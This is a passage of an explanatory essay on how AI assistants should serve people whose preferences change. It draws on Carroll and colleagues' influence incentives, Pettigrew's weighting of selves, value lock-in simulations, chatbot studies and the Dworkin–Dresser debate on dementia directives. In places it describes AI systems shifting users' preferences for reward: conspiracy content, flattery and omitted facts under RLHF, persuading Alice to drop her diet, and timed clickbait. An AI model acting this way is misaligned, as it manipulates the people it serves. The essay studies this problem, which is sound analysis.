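| ParetoUD | Every θ gives the policy at least as high a total as inaction, and no other policy that passes is better for one θ and as good for the rest | No possible self should be worse off because the assistant exists | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

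The next table shows what the best policy does in the three stories if each lasts at least three steps and they begin with the natural Bob, the ambitious Derek and the tired Diana, respectively.

| Objective | Shows Bob the content? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Nudges Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | No | Yes | No |
| Natural-shifts | No | Yes | No |
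| Constrained real-time | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only two objectives that spare both Bob and Derek, but they also leave Diana on the couch. The table omits privileged reward because its results depend on which self the designer chooses. Choosing the natural Bob, the unhappy Derek and the energised Diana would probably satisfy most readers, but the designer would have to decide each case in advance.

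### Which objective current training resembles

Developers seldom choose among these objectives deliberately, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods approximately optimise some of them. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually treat clicks and other engagement as the reward. Users click according to their preferences at that moment, so these systems roughly maximise real-time reward.

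Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward if each word of a chatbot's answer counts as a step. Annotators compare answers after reading them, so a chatbot can earn a high score by swaying them as they read. Flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of awkward facts could all help. If the whole answer counts as one step, the method looks more like myopic reward.

Initial reward most closely matches the practice of learning a reward model from someone and then training a system to score highly on it over long conversations. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns after he would have begun to question them. Discounting old choices, as Son and colleagues do, makes the reward model more current, but an assistant that optimises that model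 for a year still serves the preferences the person had at the start of the year.

The lunch-choice model of Evans and colleagues is closer to privileged reward, because it treats what someone wants from a distance as their real preference. The same is true of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

These comparisons require some generous assumptions, including that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from the information it has. In practice, a chatbot's reward model pools the choices of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to a privileged reward function that nobody deliberately chose.

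### Why ParetoUD often permits only inaction

ParetoUD lets any possible self veto a policy. The natural Bob gives a step −100 instead of 10 if it shows him a conspiracy theory, so showing him even one lowers his total by 110 points. Every policy that shows the content therefore fails. By the same calculation, so does every policy that nudges Diana.

The objective does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor prefers both careers to remaining undecided, so the objective allows persuasion in either direction.

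The assistant has fewer options in Alice's case. Suppose that she orders her own food if the assistant does nothing. The assistant would make things worse by her June standards if it blocked burgers, and by her January standards if it made them easier to order. It could still find her a cheaper supplier for meals she would have ordered anyway, as long as she didn't spend the savings on more burgers.

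Each additional self makes the test harder to pass. Even a self who would exist only if the assistant created him has a veto, such as a Bob who believes conspiracy theories because the system showed them to him. The designer also has to define what counts as inaction, which is hard for a news feed because it must show something. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

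Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, since it can't be worse than itself, so ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real life. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and would rather set limits on it. Inaction can also do harm that the test doesn't count. If Diana spends years on the couch because her tired self rejected every nudge, ParetoUD treats this as the neutral baseline.

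### Weighing past, present and future selves

An assistant could also seek a compromise between a person's selves. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats past, present and future selves like members of a group who must reach one decision. He intends his rule for people making their own choices, but an assistant could apply it on someone's behalf.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction, and scores the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would score that job at 10. The conservation job wouldn't change her values. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w. The police job is then worth 3w + 10(1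 − w), and the conservation job is worth 5. She should join the police if w is below 5/7.

In general, the value of an option is

Σ over outcomes of P(outcome) × (w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ)

Each U is how much one of the person's selves values that outcome, and the weights add up to 1. The probabilities are the person's current ones. Pettigrew sees no need to average beliefs across selves, because all the selves are trying to find the same truth and the present self can already consider what the others knew. But he does average values, because a self whose values the decision left out would have grounds for complaint.

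To apply the rule to Alice, suppose her selves score the two options as follows on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | January's Alice | June's Alice | Next year's Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep refusing burgers | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Order burgers | 1 | 7 | 8 |

If Alice's selves in January, June and next year get equal weight, refusing to order the burger is worth 6 and ordering it is worth about 5.3, so the assistant should follow her instruction. If January gets 20% of the weight, June 50% and next year 30%, refusing is worth 5.1 and ordering 6.1, so the assistant should order the burger. If June and next year share the remaining weight equally, refusing is worth more only if January gets more than 3/11 of the total, about 27%.

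Her records don't show whether the right figure is 20% or 33%. The essay *choosing for changing selves i* offers some reasons for giving weight to each self. Future selves have a claim because they will live with the decision, and past selves may have one because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. If January's Alice ate months of salads she didn't enjoy, and June's Alice has healthier blood tests as a result, June's Alice may owe her something. January's Alice has a weaker claim if she only wrote an instruction and left her later selves to eat the salads.

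Pettigrew's other examples support different answers about which self's preferences should count. Blandine dreamed for years of playing in a band but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. When offers from a band and a university arrive on the same day, it would be odd for her to join the band out of loyalty to her former self. Fernando can make a binding pledge to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have it. Some people would admire the pledge, and others would call it unfair to the older Fernando, who has to live on what remains.

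Weighting also doesn't remove the problem that Bob illustrates. Suppose the natural Bob and the influenced Bob score two possible lives, one with conspiracy theories and one without. The life without them gets 10, because Bob keeps his natural outlook throughout. The natural Bob gives the other life −100, and the influenced Bob gives it 100. If the natural Bob has a weight below 45%, the weighted sum is higher if the assistant makes him a conspiracy theorist. The same concern applies to next year's Alice, who gives burgers an 8 after she has stopped worrying about her health, perhaps because the assistant reassured her.

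### Putting different selves on one scale

A weighted sum makes sense only if every self uses the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to averaging temperatures, which makes no sense if some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Suppose we double June's scores to 6 for refusing and 14 for ordering. June's Alice has the same preferences as before, but with equal weights refusing is now worth 7 and ordering about 7.7, so the decision flips from refusing to ordering. Her choices depend only on β times the gap between her scores, so we can't tell from them which numbers are right.

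A system that maximizes the real-time total can influence a person even when both the original and the influenced self would rather it did nothing. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The system influences the person only because the influenced self gives both actions higher scores.

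Selves might also exaggerate to get their way. If the natural Bob reported −1,000 for conspiracy content instead of −100, a system that maximises real-time reward would leave him alone over 12 steps or fewer, but would still influence him over 13. The influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. ParetoUD avoids this problem because it never adds one self's scores to another's, which may be its best feature.

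How we describe the outcomes can also matter. Suppose January's Alice gave burgers a score of 1 because she thought there was an 80% chance that they would damage her health. She would score them 0 if they damaged her health and 5 if they didn't. Her latest tests put the chance of damage at only 20%. If the assistant keeps her old score of 1, it also keeps her outdated belief. If it combines her January values with today's evidence, her score for burgers becomes 4. With equal weights and her other scores unchanged, ordering is then worth about 6.3 and refusing 6, so the assistant should order the burger.

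Pettigrew recognises that his rule can give different answers depending on how detailed the descriptions of outcomes are. He proposes including everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. That would be a lot for Alice to list, and an assistant would have to infer most of it.

### Experiences nobody can score in advance

The discussion so far has treated the future scores as known. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't know them in advance, because some experiences teach things that can be learned only by having them. For example, someone who has never had a child can't know what it would be like for them, and so can't say how much they would value it. Having a child may also change what they care about, which makes their present values a poor guide.

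Pettigrew has spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. Adopting would leave him less time for his friends. He would dislike that given his current values, but he has watched some of his friends come to value time with their children more. He treats this as ordinary uncertainty, because each possible outcome includes the values he would have in it. If 70% of similar people score parenthood at 9 and the rest score it at 2, the expected score is 6.9. An assistant with records from millions of users could estimate such figures better than any individual.

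Paul replies that a person who chooses this way isn't choosing authentically, because they are relying on statistics about other people instead of imagining their own future. This seems to matter more for having a child than for trying a new restaurant. It is also a reason to be cautious about an assistant that chooses for someone, however good its statistics are. Tomašev and colleagues draw a different lesson from Paul's work, which is that an assistant that anchors someone to their current values may prevent the experiences through which people's values normally change.

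### Approval after the fact

If people can't judge an experience beforehand, we might let them judge it afterwards. Kanwal and Tran extend the DR-MDP in a way that partly does this. Their assistant tries to improve the person's well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy several constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person's final self may be with what happened. Dissatisfaction is high if that self would have preferred a readily available alternative.

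On its own, this constraint would let the system convert Bob, because once he was a conspiracy theorist he would be glad it had. Kanwal and Tran intend other constraints to rule out manipulating people and distorting their beliefs, and preventing Bob's conversion would depend mostly on those. They sketch the approach but do not present a tested system.

L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the same worry about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. As Pettigrew explains in a later paper, one test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person approves of it. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, they may approve afterwards only because of that change.

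A person may also end up disapproving of whatever she chooses. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Because she will regret either choice, a strict version of reflective endorsement would forbid an assistant from helping her write the novel and from leaving it unwritten. The limit on dissatisfaction therefore has to allow for some regret.

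### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidance combines present instructions with some attention to people's deeper values. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. OpenAI still treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what someone values. A new part of the Spec explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

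In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI also said it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That would rule out the crudest form of real-time reward, in which clicks count as satisfaction.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

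Alice's two requests are both instructions, so treating instructions as the clearest signal doesn't settle which one to follow. Asking what she would endorse on reflection doesn't settle it either if she thought carefully in January and has thought carefully again since. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the revised Model Spec similar in philosophy to the previous version. His main new criticism is that several considerations already support the same answer in many of the added examples, so these examples give little guidance on difficult cases.

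Even if the assistant asks Alice whether she still wants her January instruction, her answer may depend on how it words the question. She could easily say yes to both "Do you still want me to protect your health?" and "Shall I stop refusing your orders?", although the first yes would keep the instruction and the second would cancel it.

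## When the assistant causes the change

The wording of a question might sway Alice's answer once, but an assistant she talks to every day has far more opportunities to change what she wants. If it does, serving her latest preferences partly means serving preferences that the assistant created.

### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an assistant that does nothing. A policy influences the person if following it, rather than doing nothing, changes the probability of at least one sequence of cognitive states the person might go through.

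Suppose Alice, left alone, has a 20% chance of losing interest in her diet by June. An assistant that raises the chance to 60% by soothing her worries influences her. So does one that lowers it to 5% by encouraging her every morning, because making a change less likely is also influence. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend the effect, and it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

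An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. If at least one maximising policy leaves the person to develop as they would have anyway, there is no incentive, but the assistant may still follow a policy that changes them.

### Looking further ahead

A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways a longer horizon affects influence. It makes slower kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to increase the total reward, and can bring later losses of reward into that total.

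All three can occur in one example. Suppose Alice scores each day at 5 if the assistant leaves her alone. It could instead spend 30 days persuading her that her health worries are exaggerated. She would find this tiresome and score those days at 3, but would then relax and score each day at 6. After a year her health would fail, and she would score each day at 2. The table shows her total score, with each day judged by how she feels at the time.

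| Horizon in days | Leave her alone | Start persuading her on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 21 |
| 60 | 300 | 270 |
| 120 | 600 | 630 |
| 730 | 3,650 | 2,830 |

A system that plans 7 days ahead can't finish persuading her in that time. At 60 days it can, but the benefit is too small to make up for the tiresome month. At 120 days the benefit is large enough, but at 730 days the harm to her health makes starting immediately a bad plan. The system could do better still by leaving her alone for the first year and persuading her in the second, for a total of 3,925, because her health would then fail only after the 730 days are over.

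Carroll and colleagues' first theorem gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. It applies when there are no chance events and the person has two possible cognitive states, with an action that moves them permanently from the first to the second. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward by the changed person's scores than any policy that never changes them earns by the original person's scores. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. Any reward lost in bringing about the change doesn't matter, because the loss happens once and the gain continues indefinitely. If Alice's health never failed, her average would rise from 5 to 6 and the theorem would apply.

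Shortening the system's horizon doesn't solve the problem, as clickbait shows. Suppose a reader scores an ordinary news story at 5 and a clickbait story at 8. After clickbait she feels cheated and scores the next item at 0, but one news story restores her trust. A system that looks only one item ahead shows her clickbait whenever she trusts it. Its total score over ten items is 40, while showing only news would score 50. A system that plans all ten items shows nine news stories and then one piece of clickbait, which scores 53. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

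### What would have happened otherwise

These definitions depend on what counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, because a feed that ranks stories by readers' votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the system that showed ordinary news would count as the one influencing people.

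Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the comparison to fit the setting. For example, an assistant that teaches might be compared with a human tutor. They also warn that using no intervention as the comparison works badly when someone's life is already heading towards addiction or violence, because leaving the person alone would count as the ideal.

Switching an assistant off is also different from never having had one. If Alice has relied on her assistant for five years, switching it off won't give her the habits she would have formed without it. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares her with how she would be if she had never had the assistant, but by then nobody can observe that.

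### How an assistant can hold someone in the past

An assistant can influence people even if nothing rewards it for doing so. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, each assistant only learns its user's values and reflects them back. The model has two update rules:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w × (E(t) − V(t)) + friends' influence + random exploration

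V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. The first rule makes M a moving average of the user's past values, and the learning rate λ sets how quickly M updates. In the second rule, α is how strongly the assistant pulls V towards M, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience.

Suppose Alice retires. Her values and the assistant's model both start at 0, and the values that would suit retirement are at 1. If the pull is 0.3, λ and w are both 0.1, and we ignore friends and random exploration, her values move as follows.

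| Step | Alice without an assistant | Alice with an assistant | The assistant's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

At the second step, experience moves Alice forward by 0.09 and the assistant pulls her back by 0.03. She needs 22 steps to get nine-tenths of the way without the assistant and 101 with it. If the assistant learned five times as fast, with λ at 0.5, she would need 37 steps.

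Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect value lock-in, where a system holds a person or society to values it learned from them earlier. They simulated 1,000 users, describing each user's values with 60 numbers. After a large, sudden change in circumstances, users whose assistants pulled weakly on their values (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later, and they kept using their assistants. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but these users and their assistants had both stayed close to the old values, so the users had little reason to stop.

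When circumstances drift at a steady rate, the user lags behind them by (α + λ)/(λ × w) steps. With the researchers' default settings, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. The researchers prove that, in this model, a stronger pull always increases the total error. They suggest weakening the pull and speeding up the assistant's learning when a user's values no longer fit their circumstances. But the assistant would then need to know which values do fit, and that is much harder than knowing what the user currently values.

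The simulation uses no data from real users, gives every user the same susceptibility, and assumes that adapting to society is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them.

### Would a manipulated person approve?

Reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied a person's final self may be, is one of five requirements in Kanwal and Tran's approach, Constructive Alignment. The other four work as follows:

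- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Bounded influence limits how far their preferences may move from where they would have been under a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment favours keeping their options open when the assistant is unsure what they want.

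A manipulated person could easily pass the endorsement test, as Bob's case showed. The test could even encourage manipulation. Suppose the plan an assistant thinks best for Alice would leave her dissatisfied. The assistant could satisfy the test by changing the plan, or by changing Alice until she no longer minded.

The other requirements prevent some of these cases. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the assistant could tell the theories were false. It might not protect Alice from an assistant that kept telling her true things about how good burgers taste and never mentioned her health, because what she cares about could change without her beliefs becoming less accurate.

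Bounded influence might stop that assistant. At each step, the distance between the person's expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline must stay below a cap, and the sum of these distances over all steps must stay within a budget. If the assistant shifts Alice's preferences by 1 point and the budget is 30, the change can last for 30 steps. A welcome change uses up the budget just as fast, so a small budget would rule out most lasting improvements.

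The formula also compares averages, which can hide large effects. An assistant equally likely to turn Alice into a strict vegetarian or a devoted meat-eater could leave her expected preferences unchanged. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the full set of probabilities. Whether a manipulated person would pass all five tests therefore depends partly on the baseline, the measure of distance and the thresholds, which Kanwal and Tran leave open.

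Someone's approval is better evidence if we also know how they came to give it. The researcher Nora Ammann calls the underlying question the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her work on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate. They suggest letting people score changes in themselves as well as outcomes. In January, Alice could say she wouldn't mind coming to like burgers because her blood tests had improved, but would object if it happened because the assistant had worn her down.

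This wouldn't settle every case. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach self-control and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. A child can't approve of an education beforehand, and an adult's later approval is partly a product of that education. Most of us still think teaching children self-control is legitimate, so prior consent can't be the whole test. The same question arises when a relative who helps someone make decisions also puts pressure on them.

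### Conversations that change whom people confide in

Experiments show that chatbots can change at least one kind of preference. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6.

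Among the 944 people in the combined analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap seems to come from people who talked to a person and then became less likely to prefer an AI. In that group, the preference for AI fell by about 17 points, from 62%. Among those who talked to an AI, it rose by only about 2 points, from about 68%. The questions before and after the conversation were worded slightly differently, and there was no group that talked to nobody. The experiments therefore measure an AI's influence compared with that of a human listener, not compared with having no conversation.

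The month-long trial comes closer to that comparison. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both an AI and a person.

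| Topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start, so the researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences. After this adjustment, the odds of choosing an AI were about 3 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the group that could discuss anything. The odds of choosing a person were 44% lower in the personal group than in the non-personal group. The fall in choosing a person wasn't clearly different between the group that could discuss anything and the non-personal group.

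This is good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered, since all three groups used the same chatbot every day. But the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many missed surveys or daily tasks. The results would be misleading if people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were especially likely to drop out of the personal group. The trial recorded what people said they would prefer, not whom they confided in, and it didn't check whether the change lasted.

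The change may not have been bad. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They may have learned that it was better than they expected, which would be a change in belief. But in the longer trial, participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, and people who were already growing to like the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings. If validation does cause the shift, rewarding a chatbot for repeat conversations could create an influence incentive.

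### What happens when the help stops

Assistants may also change what people can do for themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5 while they worked on fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems and the control group solved 74%. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass that check by copying its answers. This probably exaggerated the gap.

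In the second experiment, they instead tested everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. This is a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The AI group also skipped more problems (10% compared with 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Both kinds of user had done similarly well on the first test. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in learning from the start.

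A longer trial in a school found a larger effect. According to Liu and colleagues' *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without the AI. Liu and colleagues add that a version designed to guide students instead of simply answering them reduced the harm.

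Together, these trials are fairly strong evidence that getting answers from an AI can leave people less able to do the same task alone. They don't show that people lose abilities they already had, because the control groups also got more unaided practice. The tasks were schoolwork and short exercises, such as fraction problems, so the results don't show that people get worse at deciding how to live.

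If something similar happens with everyday decisions, it could affect how much an assistant defers to the people it helps. In the simple off-switch example, an assistant that is 75% confident in its own judgment should defer to someone who is right 77% of the time, but not to someone who is right 71%. Suppose Alice's reliability falls from 77% to 71% because the assistant has been making her decisions. The assistant would then stop deferring to her, and she would get even less practice.

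## Dworkin, Dresser and the authority of the earlier self

People who are out of the habit of making decisions may regain it with practice, but someone with advanced dementia will probably never again be able to review an earlier decision. Dworkin argued that the decision should then stand, even if the person now seems happy and wants something different. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors and families should sometimes set it aside for the sake of the person in their care.

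### The real Margo and the imagined directive

Margo was a real woman, but Dworkin invented her directive refusing life-saving treatment when he told her story in *Life's Dominion* (1993), as Carter recounts.

Because the directive is imaginary, nobody can check why Margo signed it or how much she knew about dementia at the time, and both questions affect the argument. Dresser left the directive out when she spoke about Margo to the President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body. The transcript, *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), records her asking whether a family should be free to refuse antibiotics for Margo's pneumonia because of a vague idea of the person she once was.

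### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

Dworkin's first argument concerns Margo's right to run her own life. It goes roughly as follows:

1. We respect people's decisions so that they can shape their lives by their own values, not because they are the best judges of their own interests.
2. Only someone with a general capacity to direct a life in this way has a right to autonomy.
3. Margo has lost that capacity, so autonomy gives us no reason to follow her present wishes.
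4. While she had it, she decided how others should treat her if she developed dementia, and she didn't change her mind before losing it.
5. How a life ends is part of its overall shape, so that decision was an exercise of her autonomy.
6. We therefore respect her autonomy by following the directive, even if it contradicts what she wants now.

Dworkin's name for the authority of such earlier decisions is precedent autonomy.

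Dworkin first rejects what he calls the evidentiary view, on which we let people decide for themselves because they usually know best what is good for them. This view would give little authority to Margo's wishes, past or present, because her present judgment is unreliable and her earlier self was guessing about a condition she had never experienced. Dworkin objects that we also respect decisions that people know to be bad for them. For example, a patient may refuse treatment they need because they think others need it more, and we don't override the refusal.

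Dworkin prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy makes each of us responsible for living by a coherent sense of our own character and convictions. The right to autonomy belongs to everyone with the general capacity to do this, including those who use it badly. He doesn't think a patient has this capacity "periodically", on her lucid days, if her wishes are very different each time, because directing a life requires some consistency over time.

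To defend precedent autonomy, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. The man later needs blood to survive and pleads for it. If he is still capable of autonomy, Dworkin would give him the transfusion, even if we were confident that he would be appalled the next day at having received it. If an accident has left him deranged and he would be appalled once he recovered, Dworkin would withhold it. The man pleads for blood in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that a plea cancels an earlier decision only if the person making it is capable of autonomy.

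Alice resembles the man who changes his mind. As long as she can direct her own life, Dworkin's theory gives her January instruction no authority over her request for a burger.

These examples don't quite support Dworkin's conclusion about Margo. She and the deranged man both lack capacity, but he will later regret the transfusion, while she will never recover enough to regret anything. Someone could agree with Dworkin about every version of the Jehovah's Witness case and still think that we should ignore an incapable person's plea only when they will later be glad that we did. Dworkin answers that the man's future regret matters only because it confirms that he hadn't changed his mind while he was competent. That is one explanation of our reaction to the case, but a reader can reasonably think that the regret matters in itself.

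The argument also applies only to people who actually made a decision about the condition they are now in. Courts sometimes use substituted judgment instead, which means deciding for someone as they would have decided if they had capacity. In one American case, a family persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had loved physical activity he could no longer do. Dworkin thinks such reasoning can help show what is in a patient's best interests, but he denies that it respects their autonomy, because other people are choosing the ending they think fits the patient.

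### Dworkin's argument from beneficence

Many people would accept all this and still think that letting Margo die is bad for her. Dworkin's second argument denies it:

1. People have experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they judge to be good.
2. When the two conflict, critical interests matter more, because they express a person's own view of what makes their life a success.
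3. Critical interests can succeed or fail without the person noticing, so they can outlast the ability to think about them.
4. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the last view she formed still defines her critical interests.
5. According to that view, living on with dementia would make her life worse.
6. Keeping her alive is therefore against her best interests, even though she would enjoy the extra time.

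The third step is the least familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains it by comparing a past enjoyment of dolls with a sailor's love of his wooden boat. Giving an adult dolls because she enjoyed them at five is pointless, since her interest was in the enjoyment, which has gone. The sailor wanted the boat itself to survive, so it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thinks we can similarly protect Margo from a kind of life she considered undignified.

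This argument could apply to more cases than the first. If substituted judgment is evidence of a patient's best interests, then Margo's family might be able to show that treatment is bad for her even if she had left no directive, as long as they knew her values well enough.

Dworkin concludes that both autonomy and beneficence favour following the directive and letting Margo die. He admits that this is troubling. In the 1986 essay he accepts that we may be unable to refuse treatment to someone who pleads to live, and may think anyone who does refuse is inhumane. But he insists that treating such a patient violates their autonomy, even if we have other good reasons to treat them.

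Carter points out that both arguments rely on the value of living a coherent life by one's own standards. They are therefore less independent than they look, and a good objection to the importance of coherence would weaken both.

### Dresser's replies

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that we should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten a patient's death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She has challenged different steps of Dworkin's reasoning across several works.

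One reply is that many people have no settled plan for their lives, and their projects are hard to separate from their pleasures. A man who has grown roses for forty years may be unable to say whether he values the garden or just likes being in it. This challenges the ranking of critical interests above experiential ones, because he may not have two separate kinds of interest to rank. Dworkin's defenders can answer that someone who takes the trouble to refuse treatment in advance probably does have a view about how her life should end. That seems right for a directive written in her own words, but it is less convincing for the vague documents that Dresser describes as typical, in which people refuse extraordinary measures if they are about to die.

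Carter adds that even people with firm plans abandon them. At 18, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life without a chance at a musical career would be incomplete. Carter later gave up the idea, partly after noticing that the music was bad. If a coherent life can include a change like this, it is hard to see why it can't include Margo's contentment. Dworkin would presumably answer that Carter thought about music and changed course, while Margo just forgot. This answer shifts the emphasis from whether a life is coherent to whether the person is responsible for the change.

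Dresser also argues that people write directives about conditions they understand poorly, and that the documents may not express what they want. She told the President's Council on Bioethics about a study in which dialysis patients completed directives for advanced Alzheimer's disease and then said how strictly they wanted others to follow them. About a third wanted strict obedience, another third wanted their families and doctors to have some leeway, and the rest wanted the directive ignored completely. Dresser suggested that this last group may have written directives only because they were in the study.

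Poor foresight weakens Dworkin's second argument, from critical interests, more than his first, from autonomy. If Margo imagined dementia as constant misery, her directive is weak evidence that a happy life with dementia conflicts with her critical interests. The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on her knowing what was best for her, only on her having made the decision herself, and people make serious decisions about marriage and careers with little idea of what will follow. However, they can usually get out of those decisions, while Margo can't get out of hers.

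Defenders also dispute how ignorant people are when they write directives. According to The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia*, those who write the most assertive directives often know a great deal about dementia. Someone who has nursed a parent through it has seen much of what she is refusing, although only from the outside. In *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Bae argues that better ways of recording and interpreting directives would meet many of Dresser's concerns. The dialysis study suggests that asking people how much leeway they want to give would be an easy improvement.

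People's values may also change as they decline. Dresser notes that when researchers question older people about treatment every year, some preferences change, and many of the people don't realise it. This casts doubt on Dworkin's assumption that Margo hadn't changed her mind while she was competent. Under his theory, a directive loses its authority if its author comes to accept life with early dementia, but she might never tell anyone that she has.

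Dworkin gives no such authority to changes that happen after capacity is lost. Carter suggests a defence of this view. If a hallucinogenic drug made you express values that clashed with your usual character, you wouldn't want others to hold you to them afterwards. Dementia also alters the mind, so values that appear because of it may not be genuine. The philosopher Emily Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues instead that dementia is a transformative experience and that the preference changes it produces are legitimate. The comparison with the drug is weak in one respect, because the drug wears off and the person can then object. But the size of a change can't make it legitimate, since a cult can also transform people.

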